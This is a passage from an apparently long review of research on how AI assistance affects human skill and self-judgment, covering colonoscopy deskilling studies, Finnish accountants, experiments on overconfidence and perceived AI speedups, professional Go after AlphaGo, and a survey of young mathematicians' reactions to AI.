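| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. The apparent gain among less experienced doctors almost disappears when the analysis accounts for who did the colonoscopies. Three of these doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

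For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after using the AI than before, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. A lasting loss as large as the 31% drop in Poland is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Doctors who benefit more from AI might lose more skill.

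Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A quick recovery would suggest that the drop was due to attention. But nobody measured how the Norwegian doctors performed without AI during the months they were using it, so we don't know whether they had a drop to recover from.

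*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, resembles the Polish one more closely because its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. One hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from rooms with AI to 2,356 similar patients from rooms without it. They used a running total of successes and failures to track how each group of doctors changed over time.

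Doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline over the three years. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the AI arrived got better at finding them without it, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

This is good evidence against a large and steady loss of skill at that hospital, since such a loss would have had time to appear in three years. But Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may naturally improve or decline over that long a period. Without a comparison group of doctors who never had AI, nobody can tell whether the strong detectors improved because of AI or would have improved even more without it.

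Henry and East raised a different concern about the Japanese study, that the AI may have distracted doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Doctors without AI had found more large adenomas, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. They added that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, while AI mainly helps with small, subtle growths. They thought it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching had missed.

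The percentages in this exchange make the gap look larger than it is. The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but with 2,356 patients in each group, the 31 and 16 cancers found come to 1.3% and 0.7%. The reply's figures would make sense as shares of all the growths found, and AI lowers that share by finding more small growths. The dispute is mainly about whether AI distracts doctors while it is on. It does not show that they lost skill, because the same doctors found more of the cancers in the rooms without AI.

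A much larger American trial did not measure unaided performance separately. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that the Veterans Health Administration equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with AI and compared them with 97 that did not yet have it. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The researchers did not know which colonoscopies doctors had done with the AI on, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The higher rate therefore mixes aided and unaided work, and Dominitz and colleagues describe the effect on skills as undetermined.

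The American trial does help test another suspicion from the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them also used AI on other patients and may have done worse without it as a result. The American comparison facilities had no AI, so AI use could not have lowered their results. The benefit in that trial was about 5 points, compared with 8 in the earlier ones. That fits the suspicion, but doctors who left the AI off for some patients would also have reduced the benefit.

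### Accountants who lost their software

The clearest account of workers losing a skill involves ordinary software. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish firm whose accountants used a specialised program to calculate depreciation, the gradual loss in value of assets such as machines. This is difficult in Finland because company accounts and tax follow different rules. The program tracked the differences automatically and filled in the tax forms. In 2015, after the accountants had used it for at least seven years, the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that left them to do much of the work by hand.

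Several times after that, the accountants did not know how to calculate or report depreciation. They had also forgotten, or had never known, that some of the steps existed. The old program had allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, and after the change nobody did this for two years. The accountants discovered the mistake when the numbers on the balance sheet didn't match. They could not warn the firm that the new system needed this feature because they hadn't realised the old one had it.

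Some of their knowledge was also out of date. They had attended seminars on changes in tax law but did not always learn much, because they expected the program to handle the changes.

The accountants could not fix the problem just by trying harder. They studied the regulations, copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and compared the program's past results with their own calculations to work out its logic. They also wrote manuals together and took courses, and the firm paid the program's maker for help with the hardest cases. One would expect recovery to be this slow after a real loss of skill. It also fits their lack of practice, since they had done almost none of this work by hand for years, while the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI.

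The evidence comes from interviews, however, and nobody had tested the accountants before they got the program. The full study includes 25 interviews with 16 people, but the 2018 paper identifies only three who had worked with both the old system and the new one. One of the three had never done the calculations by hand, so could not have lost that skill. The new system also lacked a feature the firm needed, which caused some of the firm's troubles and would have created extra work even for well-practiced accountants.

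### Worry about losing skills

The accountants did not notice that they had lost skills until the program was gone, so workers who feel confident in their abilities may be losing as much skill as those who worry.

In a survey of 124 doctors from the American trial, a quarter were concerned about relying too much on the AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, an international survey, asked specialists who perform lung procedures how they perceived the risk of losing skills to AI. Such worries can spread through news about a single study, even if no one has lost a skill.

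Direct evidence of deskilling is much scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found it only in the Polish study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports none for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and bases its concern on research in other fields.

The concern has a longer history in fields such as aviation. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills. They also describe their own study as a way to generate hypotheses, not as proof.

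Evidence from office work is mixed and covers short periods. The software engineers who learned less about a new library with AI had no earlier knowledge of it to lose. The senior patent lawyers in Autor's trial were already skilled at their work and showed no loss of that skill. But they kept drafting and revising patents throughout, so the trial does not show what would happen to lawyers who let AI do that work for years.

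## How accurately people judge their own performance and ability

The Finnish accountants realized what they had forgotten only after their program was gone. While they were using it, they had little reason to suspect they had forgotten anything, because the program filled in the forms the same way whether or not they understood them.

People can't observe their own ability directly, so they infer it from cues such as how easy the work felt, how fast it went and how good the result looks. A translator who easily finishes a page in ten minutes and likes how it reads will conclude that they translate well. When the translator works alone, that conclusion is usually right, because quick, easy work and a good text mostly come from skill. If an AI drafts the page, even a translator with a poor grasp of the language gets the same cues.

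After working with an AI, people can misjudge how good the joint result is, how much the AI helped, or how well they would do alone. The same person can overrate one of these and underrate another, as the trainee lawyer did with the joint result and their own ability.

### Cues that stop tracking ability

Koch describes a 301-person experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that readers also come to feel they understand the subject better, because it is hard to tell understanding an explanation from having read a fluent one. The experiment measured confidence in the AI's answers, so the claim about readers' sense of their own understanding is Koch's inference.

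Koch also cites *As Confidence Aligns*, a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed how confident the AI sounded. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and feedback during the task only partly reduced it.

The finished product is a poor cue to a person's own ability because some of it is the AI's work. In the logic-puzzle experiment from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who used help got 0.22 more objects correct per minute with it than they later did without it, so their assisted performance overstated their later performance by about 6%. That error is small, but each request for help revealed the position of only one object. The error could be much larger with a chatbot that solves the whole puzzle.

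A session that feels difficult can mislead people in the other direction. One of the Othello players in Li and colleagues' experiment, P4, lost the assisted game with 19 discs and rated their success at 2 out of 7. P4 had asked the assistant about general principles, never requested a move, and complained that it was "not helpful". In the two games without the assistant, P4 averaged 36 discs, which tied for the best result in the study. Li and colleagues picked P4 as an extreme case, so this example shows that a frustrating session can precede good unaided play, but not how often it does.

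### The joint result

The most direct evidence on how people judge work done with AI comes from Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message about each problem before answering. Before and after the test, they estimated how many problems they would solve with the AI, how many without it, and how many the AI would solve alone.

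| Average score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with AI | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Participant without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

Fernandes and colleagues compared AI users with a norm group of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI for an earlier study and averaged 9.5 points. According to the paper's summary, AI users scored three points above the norm group and overestimated their own scores by four, but both differences are about 3.5 points before rounding.

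Much of the overestimation may have come from overrating ChatGPT. Participants thought it would get nearly 18 problems right alone, about four more than it did. (The answers varied so widely that some must have been above 20, but subgroups with less variation also averaged about 18.) When asked how they had used it, 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. For them, estimating the joint score was nearly the same as estimating ChatGPT's.

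Fernandes and colleagues estimated that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong among the 246 AI users as in the norm group, which worked without AI. The difference may not be due to AI, because the two groups came from different studies and one may have had more able, more careful or more modest people. Comparing them can show that people with AI scored higher than people usually do without it, but not what these 246 people would have scored alone or how much they would have overestimated themselves.

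Their second study suggests that it wasn't. This time they recruited their own group without AI and promised everyone a bonus of £0.50 for an accurate estimate. They analysed 452 people:

| Group | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI (245 people) | 17.1 | 13.3 | +3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 13.6 | 9.7 | +3.9 |

AI raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so they overestimated themselves about as much as people without it. Uneven exclusions weaken this comparison. The researchers recruited 250 people for each group but excluded 43 from the group without AI and only 5 from the group with it, mostly for finishing too fast. People who rushed probably scored low, and including them could have raised or lowered the group's average error, depending on their estimates. Still, this is the better of the two comparisons, and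 it gives no sign that AI made people overestimate their results more.

The same is true of their confidence in individual answers. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person are compared at random, people with AI were more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, and people without AI about 61%. Guessing would give 50%. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the low figure with AI partly to people who accepted its answers without reflection, but people without AI did no better. Law-school problems have tempting wrong answers, so people may just find it hard to tell whether they got one right.

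People who said they knew more about the technical side of AI tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so differences in claimed knowledge account for about 4% of the variation in errors. Nobody tested what participants knew about AI, and people who overrate themselves in general may have overrated both their knowledge and their scores, which would produce the same correlation. The result is a reason to doubt that knowing about AI keeps people from overestimating their work with it, but it is weak evidence that such knowledge makes them overestimate more.

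Errors of omission may be especially hard to notice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office retreat, and could ask for a plan from GPT-4. The researchers had secretly deleted one important step from each AI plan. People who asked for the AI's plan included 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those who did not. But only 15% of their plans included the deleted step, compared with 30% of the plans that people wrote without advice. A plan twice as long looks more thorough, so people may stop looking for gaps.

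Colombatto and colleagues also report that asking for advice disrupted calibration. Among people who asked, the more confident ones wrote slightly less complete plans, perhaps because they cut more of the AI's text. Among people who declined, the more confident ones seemed to write more complete plans, but that relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. Participants chose whether to ask, so those with less insight into their own planning may have been more likely to ask.

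### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves the most, while the best performers slightly underestimated how they compared with others. They argued that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so someone who doesn't see why an argument is invalid also won't see that they got the question wrong.

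Part of this pattern can arise even when people don't lack insight into their own performance. Someone who scores 4 out of 20 can overestimate their score by up to 16 points, while someone who scores 19 can overestimate by only one. Luck also contributes, because people who score unusually low on one test will often have estimated something closer to their normal score.

Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to separate a general tendency to overestimate from a lack of insight. In simplified form:

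expected score = 20 × Φ(θ)

expected estimate = 20 × Φ((θ + b)/σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, and Φ is a standard function that turns skill into the probability of solving a problem. The bias *b* raises everyone's estimate. The noise σ measures how little people know about their own skill. When σ is 1, estimates rise with skill as they should. When σ is larger, weak and strong performers both make estimates closer to the middle of the scale. A Dunning-Kruger effect requires *b* above 0 and σ above 1.

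In the norm group, *b* was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. For people with AI in the first study, *b* was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. These values imply the following errors for three levels of skill:

| Expected score | Error in the norm group | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (low) | +3.5 | +2.7 |
| 10 (middle) | +1.0 | +3.4 |
| 16.8 (high) | −1.7 | +1.7 |

Without AI, weak performers overestimated their performance and strong ones underestimated it, as Kruger and Dunning found. This pattern disappeared when people used AI, with people at every level overestimating. In the raw data, people with the lowest AI-assisted scores still overestimated by more (4.5 points) than people with the highest (1.7 points), but in the model, the general bias toward overestimation and the limited room at the top of the scale account for this difference.

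The likely reason is that the scores now mostly reflected ChatGPT's ability. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. People who differ widely in reasoning will get similar scores if they all submit the same AI's answers, so there is little difference in performance for them to overlook. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware. The result doesn't mean that weak reasoners gained insight into their own reasoning.

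The second study found a similar but less certain pattern. The noise was 1.13 with AI (margin of error 0.93 to 1.36) and 1.53 without it (1.18 to 1.96), and these ranges overlap.

### How much the AI helped

To know how much an AI has helped, people need to know what they would have achieved without it. They rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to imagine the unaided result.

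In a trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI. Most programmers who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

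The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The 19% slowdown is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the programmers' impression would have been off by more than 20 percentage points. They had themselves recorded the working times that contradicted it. But each had done only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, so a 19% difference would have been hard to notice without adding up the hours and comparing the two sets of tasks.

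Reviews of AI coding tools also find larger gains in self-reports than in objective measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) finds the most consistently positive results in studies of perceived productivity, and more neutral and negative ones in studies with objective measures. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest and lowest claims, with self-reports and vendors' figures at the top. The programmers in METR's trial and the Anthropic staff who reported a 50% gain in a survey used similar models but did different work. *Vibe Coding* therefore goes too far when it cites the similar models to attribute the difference between the two results to the method of measurement alone. METR's trial is stronger evidence that self-reports overstate gains, because it compared the same programmers' beliefs with their measured times.

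The finding that AI slowed programmers down is now out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By February, METR (2026) considered its data unreliable because some programmers declined to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

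The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time with AI, compared with 18% less for the ten programmers from the first trial. Both margins of error include zero, but the missing tasks probably make the estimated speedups too low. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, which is plausible because models had improved.

However, METR based this judgment partly on conversations with programmers, whose impressions had been wrong in 2025. A programmer who refuses to work without AI may save a great deal of time or may only think they do. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken. The update does not compare what the programmers believed with what they achieved, so it can't show whether their self-judgment had improved.

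People also overestimate the time AI saves on tasks that take a minute or two. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, report three experiments from May 2026 with 2,691 people, who could use GPT-4o. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and summarising a short text. In the second experiment, one sample predicted how long tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, and another sample did the tasks:

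| Measure | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. They also correctly predicted how much effort the task would take with AI but overestimated how much it would take alone. Both errors make AI look more useful than it is.

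People seem to have forgotten the time it takes to use a chatbot. Writing or pasting a prompt took 49 seconds on average, and waiting for and reading the answer took another 38. On the easiest tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than people without it. The experiment required people in the AI group to send a prompt even when they already knew the answer, which must have added to their times. But in the first experiment, where people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it did not save time either. Participants in that experiment used AI on 47% of tasks, while people in a separate sample predicted they would use it on 33%.

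Experience with AI did not correct the error. In the third experiment, 592 people began by either doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks without it, or filling out a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks, with or without AI as they chose. Those who had done the first tasks with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had done them without it. They also agreed less that the easy tasks were faster to do without AI, even though they were.

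This is evidence that using AI can make estimates worse, but the effect was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Both groups still tended to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues asked the question after participants had decided whether to use AI, so some may have been defending their choice. The experiment also covered only a few minutes of use. Someone who used AI for sums every day might eventually notice that it was slower, or might forget how long sums take without it.

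### Ability without AI

In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how many problems they could solve without AI. The average estimate barely changed, from 11.64 before the test to 11.61 after it, even though participants had worked on 20 problems with ChatGPT and believed they had got more than 16 right. Some may have repeated their earlier answer. People without AI typically solve between 9 and 10 of these problems, so participants probably overrated themselves, but they already did so before using ChatGPT.

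Participants' guesses imply that they credited the AI with about five points. Judging by the norm group, the actual benefit was about 3.5. On average, they overestimated the joint result, the AI's contribution and their own ability. Their estimates of the joint result and of ChatGPT's score rose during the session, while their estimates of their own ability stayed the same.

The Othello players who had lost the assistant rated their unaided play higher than the group that never had it, despite playing about equally well. They could still tell a good game from a bad one, since the correlation between players' self-ratings and their number of discs was about the same in both groups (0.41 and 0.43). They may have set themselves a lower standard or believed that they had learned something from the assistant.

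People can also mistake a clear explanation for learning. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports a study in which 85 people at European universities studied an academic concept and solved a logic puzzle with one of four chatbots. People with the standard chatbot felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. The other three chatbots required more thought, and users of one of them judged their own understanding much more accurately.

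This supports the idea that people can mistake getting an answer for understanding it. But only about 21 people used each chatbot, and nobody studied without AI. A textbook or a good lecture can produce the same false sense of understanding, so the experiment can't show that standard chatbots are worse than older ways of studying.

Many workers say that AI makes them look better than they are. Mealha (2026), in *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are*, reports on a survey of 9,684 workers in Europe and the Americas:

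| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI helped me complete work I could not have done alone | 64% |
| AI made me appear more experienced than I am | 52% |
| AI helped me take on responsibilities I did not yet feel qualified for | 43% |
| I would struggle to do parts of my current job without AI | 35% |
| I have accepted praise for work that AI substantially produced | 30% |
| I worry that my employer thinks I am more capable than I am | 25% |
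| AI-assisted work contributed to a promotion | 19% |

Workers who say that AI makes them look more experienced than they are describe how other people misjudge them. They have noticed the difference between the work and their own ability. The survey is therefore evidence against the idea that people generally believe the AI's skill is their own, even if some claim credit for it in front of their managers. But the survey doesn't measure anyone's ability, and it can't identify the people who misjudge themselves most, because workers who wrongly believe that a polished report reflects their own skill would answer that AI doesn't make them look more experienced than they are.

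Use.AI, which ran the survey, sells access to AI models. It therefore has an interest in people believing that AI lets them do work beyond their abilities, but less of an interest in the finding that a third would struggle without it. Its chief executive, Ihor Herasymov, told Mealha that employers should also check whether people can explain their work and spot flaws in an AI's answer. These checks would help managers judge what workers can do without AI and give workers the feedback they need to judge it themselves.

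### Why confidence rises in some settings and falls in others

AI has raised people's confidence in some experiments and lowered it in others:

| Setting | What people rated | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters beside a faster robot | Their competence at the task | Fell |
| Copying an AI's text | Their ability to do such tasks without AI | Fell |
| Solving law-school problems with ChatGPT | Their score without AI | No change |
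| Playing Othello after losing an assistant | Their success without it | Higher than in the group without AI |

One possible explanation is that people could separate their own contribution from the machine's more clearly in some studies than in others. People beside the robot saw two scores, and people who pasted in an AI's text knew they had written none of it. Both groups could judge themselves against the machine's good performance. The Othello players physically made every move, often after discussing it, so they could more easily count the result as partly theirs. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only how visible the two contributions are.

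Finishing a task alone may also build confidence. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, people who declined the AI's advice became more confident in themselves after writing their plans, while those who took it became more confident in the AI. Because people had chosen whether to ask for advice, the researchers ran a second study with 300 people and assigned the advice at random. They conclude that advice increased people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI.

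The evidence for the increase in self-confidence is weak. People with and without advice did not differ overall in self-confidence. The conclusion is based on a slightly weaker relationship between confidence before and after planning among people who received advice (p = 0.042), which could mean that unsure people gained confidence or that confident people lost some. The question was also ambiguous. Participants rated how confident they had been "in planning this event", and someone who had just used an AI's plan could have been rating the plan, their use of the AI or their own ability.

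Workers could feel more confident when they use AI and still worry about what they don't understand, so surveys of these feelings may seem to contradict each other. CNBC and SurveyMonkey's *Q3 2026 Quarterly AI & Jobs Survey* (2026) finds that workers who use AI feel more productive and more confident. TechRadar's *Workers are worried AI will expose they don't know how* reports that 69% of the adults in another survey were concerned that AI would reveal parts of their jobs that they don't understand. An accountant, for example, could easily trust the reports they produce with AI but dread a meeting in which they have to explain one.

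### Whether output, ability and self-judgment come apart

Koch's theory would connect many of these findings. It applies when AI improves people's output much more than their understanding, people revise their opinion of themselves to match the output, and the match between their confidence and their competence gets worse as a result, or at least does not improve.

There is good evidence that, in some settings, AI improves people's work without improving their own ability. Consultants using GPT-4, for example, produced much better data science but knew no more about it afterwards. But some of the students and lawyers who worked with AI later did better work on their own, too.

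The second condition depends on whether people revise their opinion of the joint result or of their own unaided ability. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, AI raised the average score by 3.6 points and the average estimate by 3.5. People were estimating the joint result, so they were right to raise their estimates when it improved. When people in the first study estimated their unaided ability, their estimates did not change. People who copied an AI's text even became less confident that they could do such work alone, although the text they handed in was polished. The Othello ratings fit Koch's theory better, because self-rated success was higher without any matching difference in unaided play.

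Koch's theory anticipates some of this variation, since it predicts less distortion when people have independent evidence of their competence, such as expertise, outside feedback or deliberate reflection. People who paste in an AI's answer have some such evidence, because they know they did none of the work. But since the theory can explain both rising and falling confidence, it needs to specify in advance which to expect, and Koch's propositions do so only partly. One proposition is that explanations that merely sound fluent will increase confidence more than they improve calibration, while explanations that show how the person's reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration.

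The third condition is also hard to refute, because both worse and unchanged calibration count as evidence for it. Fernandes and colleagues' second study doesn't support Koch's diagram of their results, which shows the gap between estimated and actual scores widening with AI. In that study, the gap was 3.8 points with AI and 3.9 without it.

Koch acknowledges that the direct evidence is narrow and that most of the studies test only part of the theory. Fernandes and colleagues measured people's output and self-judgment but not what they understood or could do afterwards. Li and colleagues came closer, because they scored both assisted and unaided play and collected a rating of success after each. If they had also asked players to predict their disc count before each unaided game, they could have measured overestimation directly.

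## Experts overtaken by AI: Go players and mathematicians

Few participants in these experiments had devoted their lives to Othello or law-school puzzles. Professional Go players and research mathematicians, however, spend years mastering one skill, and being good at it is often a large part of their identity. When AI overtakes them, they may lose a reason to do the work as well as a source of income. Go players have faced this since 2016, while most mathematicians first faced it in 2026.

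### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion from South Korea, four games to one. In February 2017, Leela became the first open program of this kind that players could train with.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 to see how professionals' play had changed. They used only the first 60 moves of each game because players seem to learn most from AI about the early stages. For each move, they used KataGo, a newer superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's top-rated move. The smaller the gap, the higher the move scored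 on their Decision Quality Index.

The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The analysis adjusted for differences between players, so the rise is not simply due to stronger players replacing weaker ones.

Players also became more inventive. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence missing from all earlier games in their data, and subtracted its move number from 60 to get a Novelty Index. A game that departs from known sequences at move 10 therefore scores 50. The first new move normally comes later as the archive of old games grows, but after 2016 it started to come earlier. The quality of new moves also improved, from 0.61 points below familiar moves before AI to 0.09 points below afterwards.

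Players might simply have memorised the AI's moves, so the researchers tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, but players also improved on moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's best line, where a memorised sequence would be of no use. These replies improved too.
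- They looked at new moves that KataGo would not have chosen. These also came earlier in the game than before.

These tests make it unlikely that players were only repeating long memorised sequences, but they are weaker evidence against memorising smaller pieces. A player can learn an AI's pattern for one corner of the board and use it in an otherwise new game, or copy a move that another program chose and KataGo ranks second. But recognising when the pattern fits still takes skill.

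Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making*, analyzed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the average move gave a player a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the AI's best move would have. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players made fewer errors that lowered their chance of winning by at least 10 points, and the worst mistake in a game became 4 to 7 points smaller. Young players improved the most, which Choi and colleagues attribute to greater openness to the programs and more skill in using them.

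Professional Go players train with AI but play tournaments without it, so both studies measure unaided ability. They also cover much longer periods than the trials with students. The sudden improvement after 66 years of little change is good evidence that AI helped, although something else may have changed in professional Go at the same time.

### Players who quit

The records contain only games that people chose to play. If players who disliked training with AI were more likely to quit, the later games came mostly from players it suited, and adjusting for differences between players does not solve this problem. The records also don't show whether the remaining players enjoy the game as much as before. Because professionals now prepare so heavily with AI, nobody knows how well they would play after a year without it.

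Lee Sedol is the best-known Go player to quit. When he retired in November 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best human player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). But he also had practical reasons to retire. Futurism reports that he had already left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and that his nationality kept him out of the Chinese and Japanese leagues.

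Lee emphasised enjoyment more in a 2024 interview with the New York Times. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he said, giving this as his reason for retiring (reprinted in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, 2024). He also said that losing had felt, in a sense, like his entire world collapsing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. These reasons fit his earlier ones, but he gave them five years after he retired, and he had kept competing for three years after losing to AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues quote him as saying that AlphaGo had made him realise he "must study Go more".

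Lee now runs an academy that teaches Go to children, so he seems to have lost interest in competing but not in Go itself. His opinion of AI is mixed. The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that he compared learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet. But in *8 years later*, published on Google's own website, Lee (2024) describes how Go became more popular in Korea after the match and how players use AI to look for new ideas.

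Lee Sang Hoon, Lee Sedol's older brother, was also shocked by the loss to AlphaGo, but he still plays professionally and trains with AI. Lee Sedol complained in 2019 that being number one no longer meant being the best, which may matter less to the many professionals who were never number one.

### A survey of young mathematicians

AI overtook mathematicians within a few months. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. In September, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. No one had solved one of these million-dollar problems for 20 years.

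Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then asked other young researchers how they felt about AI in mathematics. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and 15% were postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate, and most worked in pure mathematics. The survey was open from September 17 to October 8 and was shared through department mailing lists, word of mouth and group chats.

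The answers were mostly gloomy, as the figures listed by Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, show:

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to do research as a result of AI | 77% less | 10% more |
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

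Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that about 77% of respondents would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. A third of those who answered this question chose "very unhappy", and only six people chose "very happy". Most respondents still use AI. Among those who described their use, 85% use it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes and 54% to prove particular results. Of those with a paid subscription, 62% pay for at least part of it themselves.

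Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal "temperature check" and warn that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and the groups they contacted. People who were upset about AI may also have been more likely to answer. Nearly all the answers came in before October 6, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, and every answer came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Opinions may have changed since then.

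The career question is also easy to overinterpret because it asked only whether the chance of staying had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". Someone who went from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who went from 95% to 5%. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to.

Lower motivation does not necessarily mean less work. One respondent felt sadder about research but also more pressured to spend time working and produce results, in the hope of staying in mathematics. The survey did not measure hours or output.

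### Fear for the job and loss of interest

A mathematician who loves the work may leave because there are no jobs, and one with a secure job may find the work has become dull. Better funding would help only the first. The survey had separate questions about motivation and job prospects, but none about why people's motivation had changed.

The researchers published a random selection of about half the written comments, and some of these are clearly about jobs. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI for a professor and $40,000 a year on a postdoc. Another feared that hiring committees would expect dozens of papers, produced by people who don't fully understand them.

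Other comments are about the work. One respondent had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to see the solutions, but missed struggling with a problem. Another had spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, then saw AI immediately find a much shorter one. This respondent decided to stop doing such proofs and now concentrates on concepts, but isn't sure whether that is good or bad.

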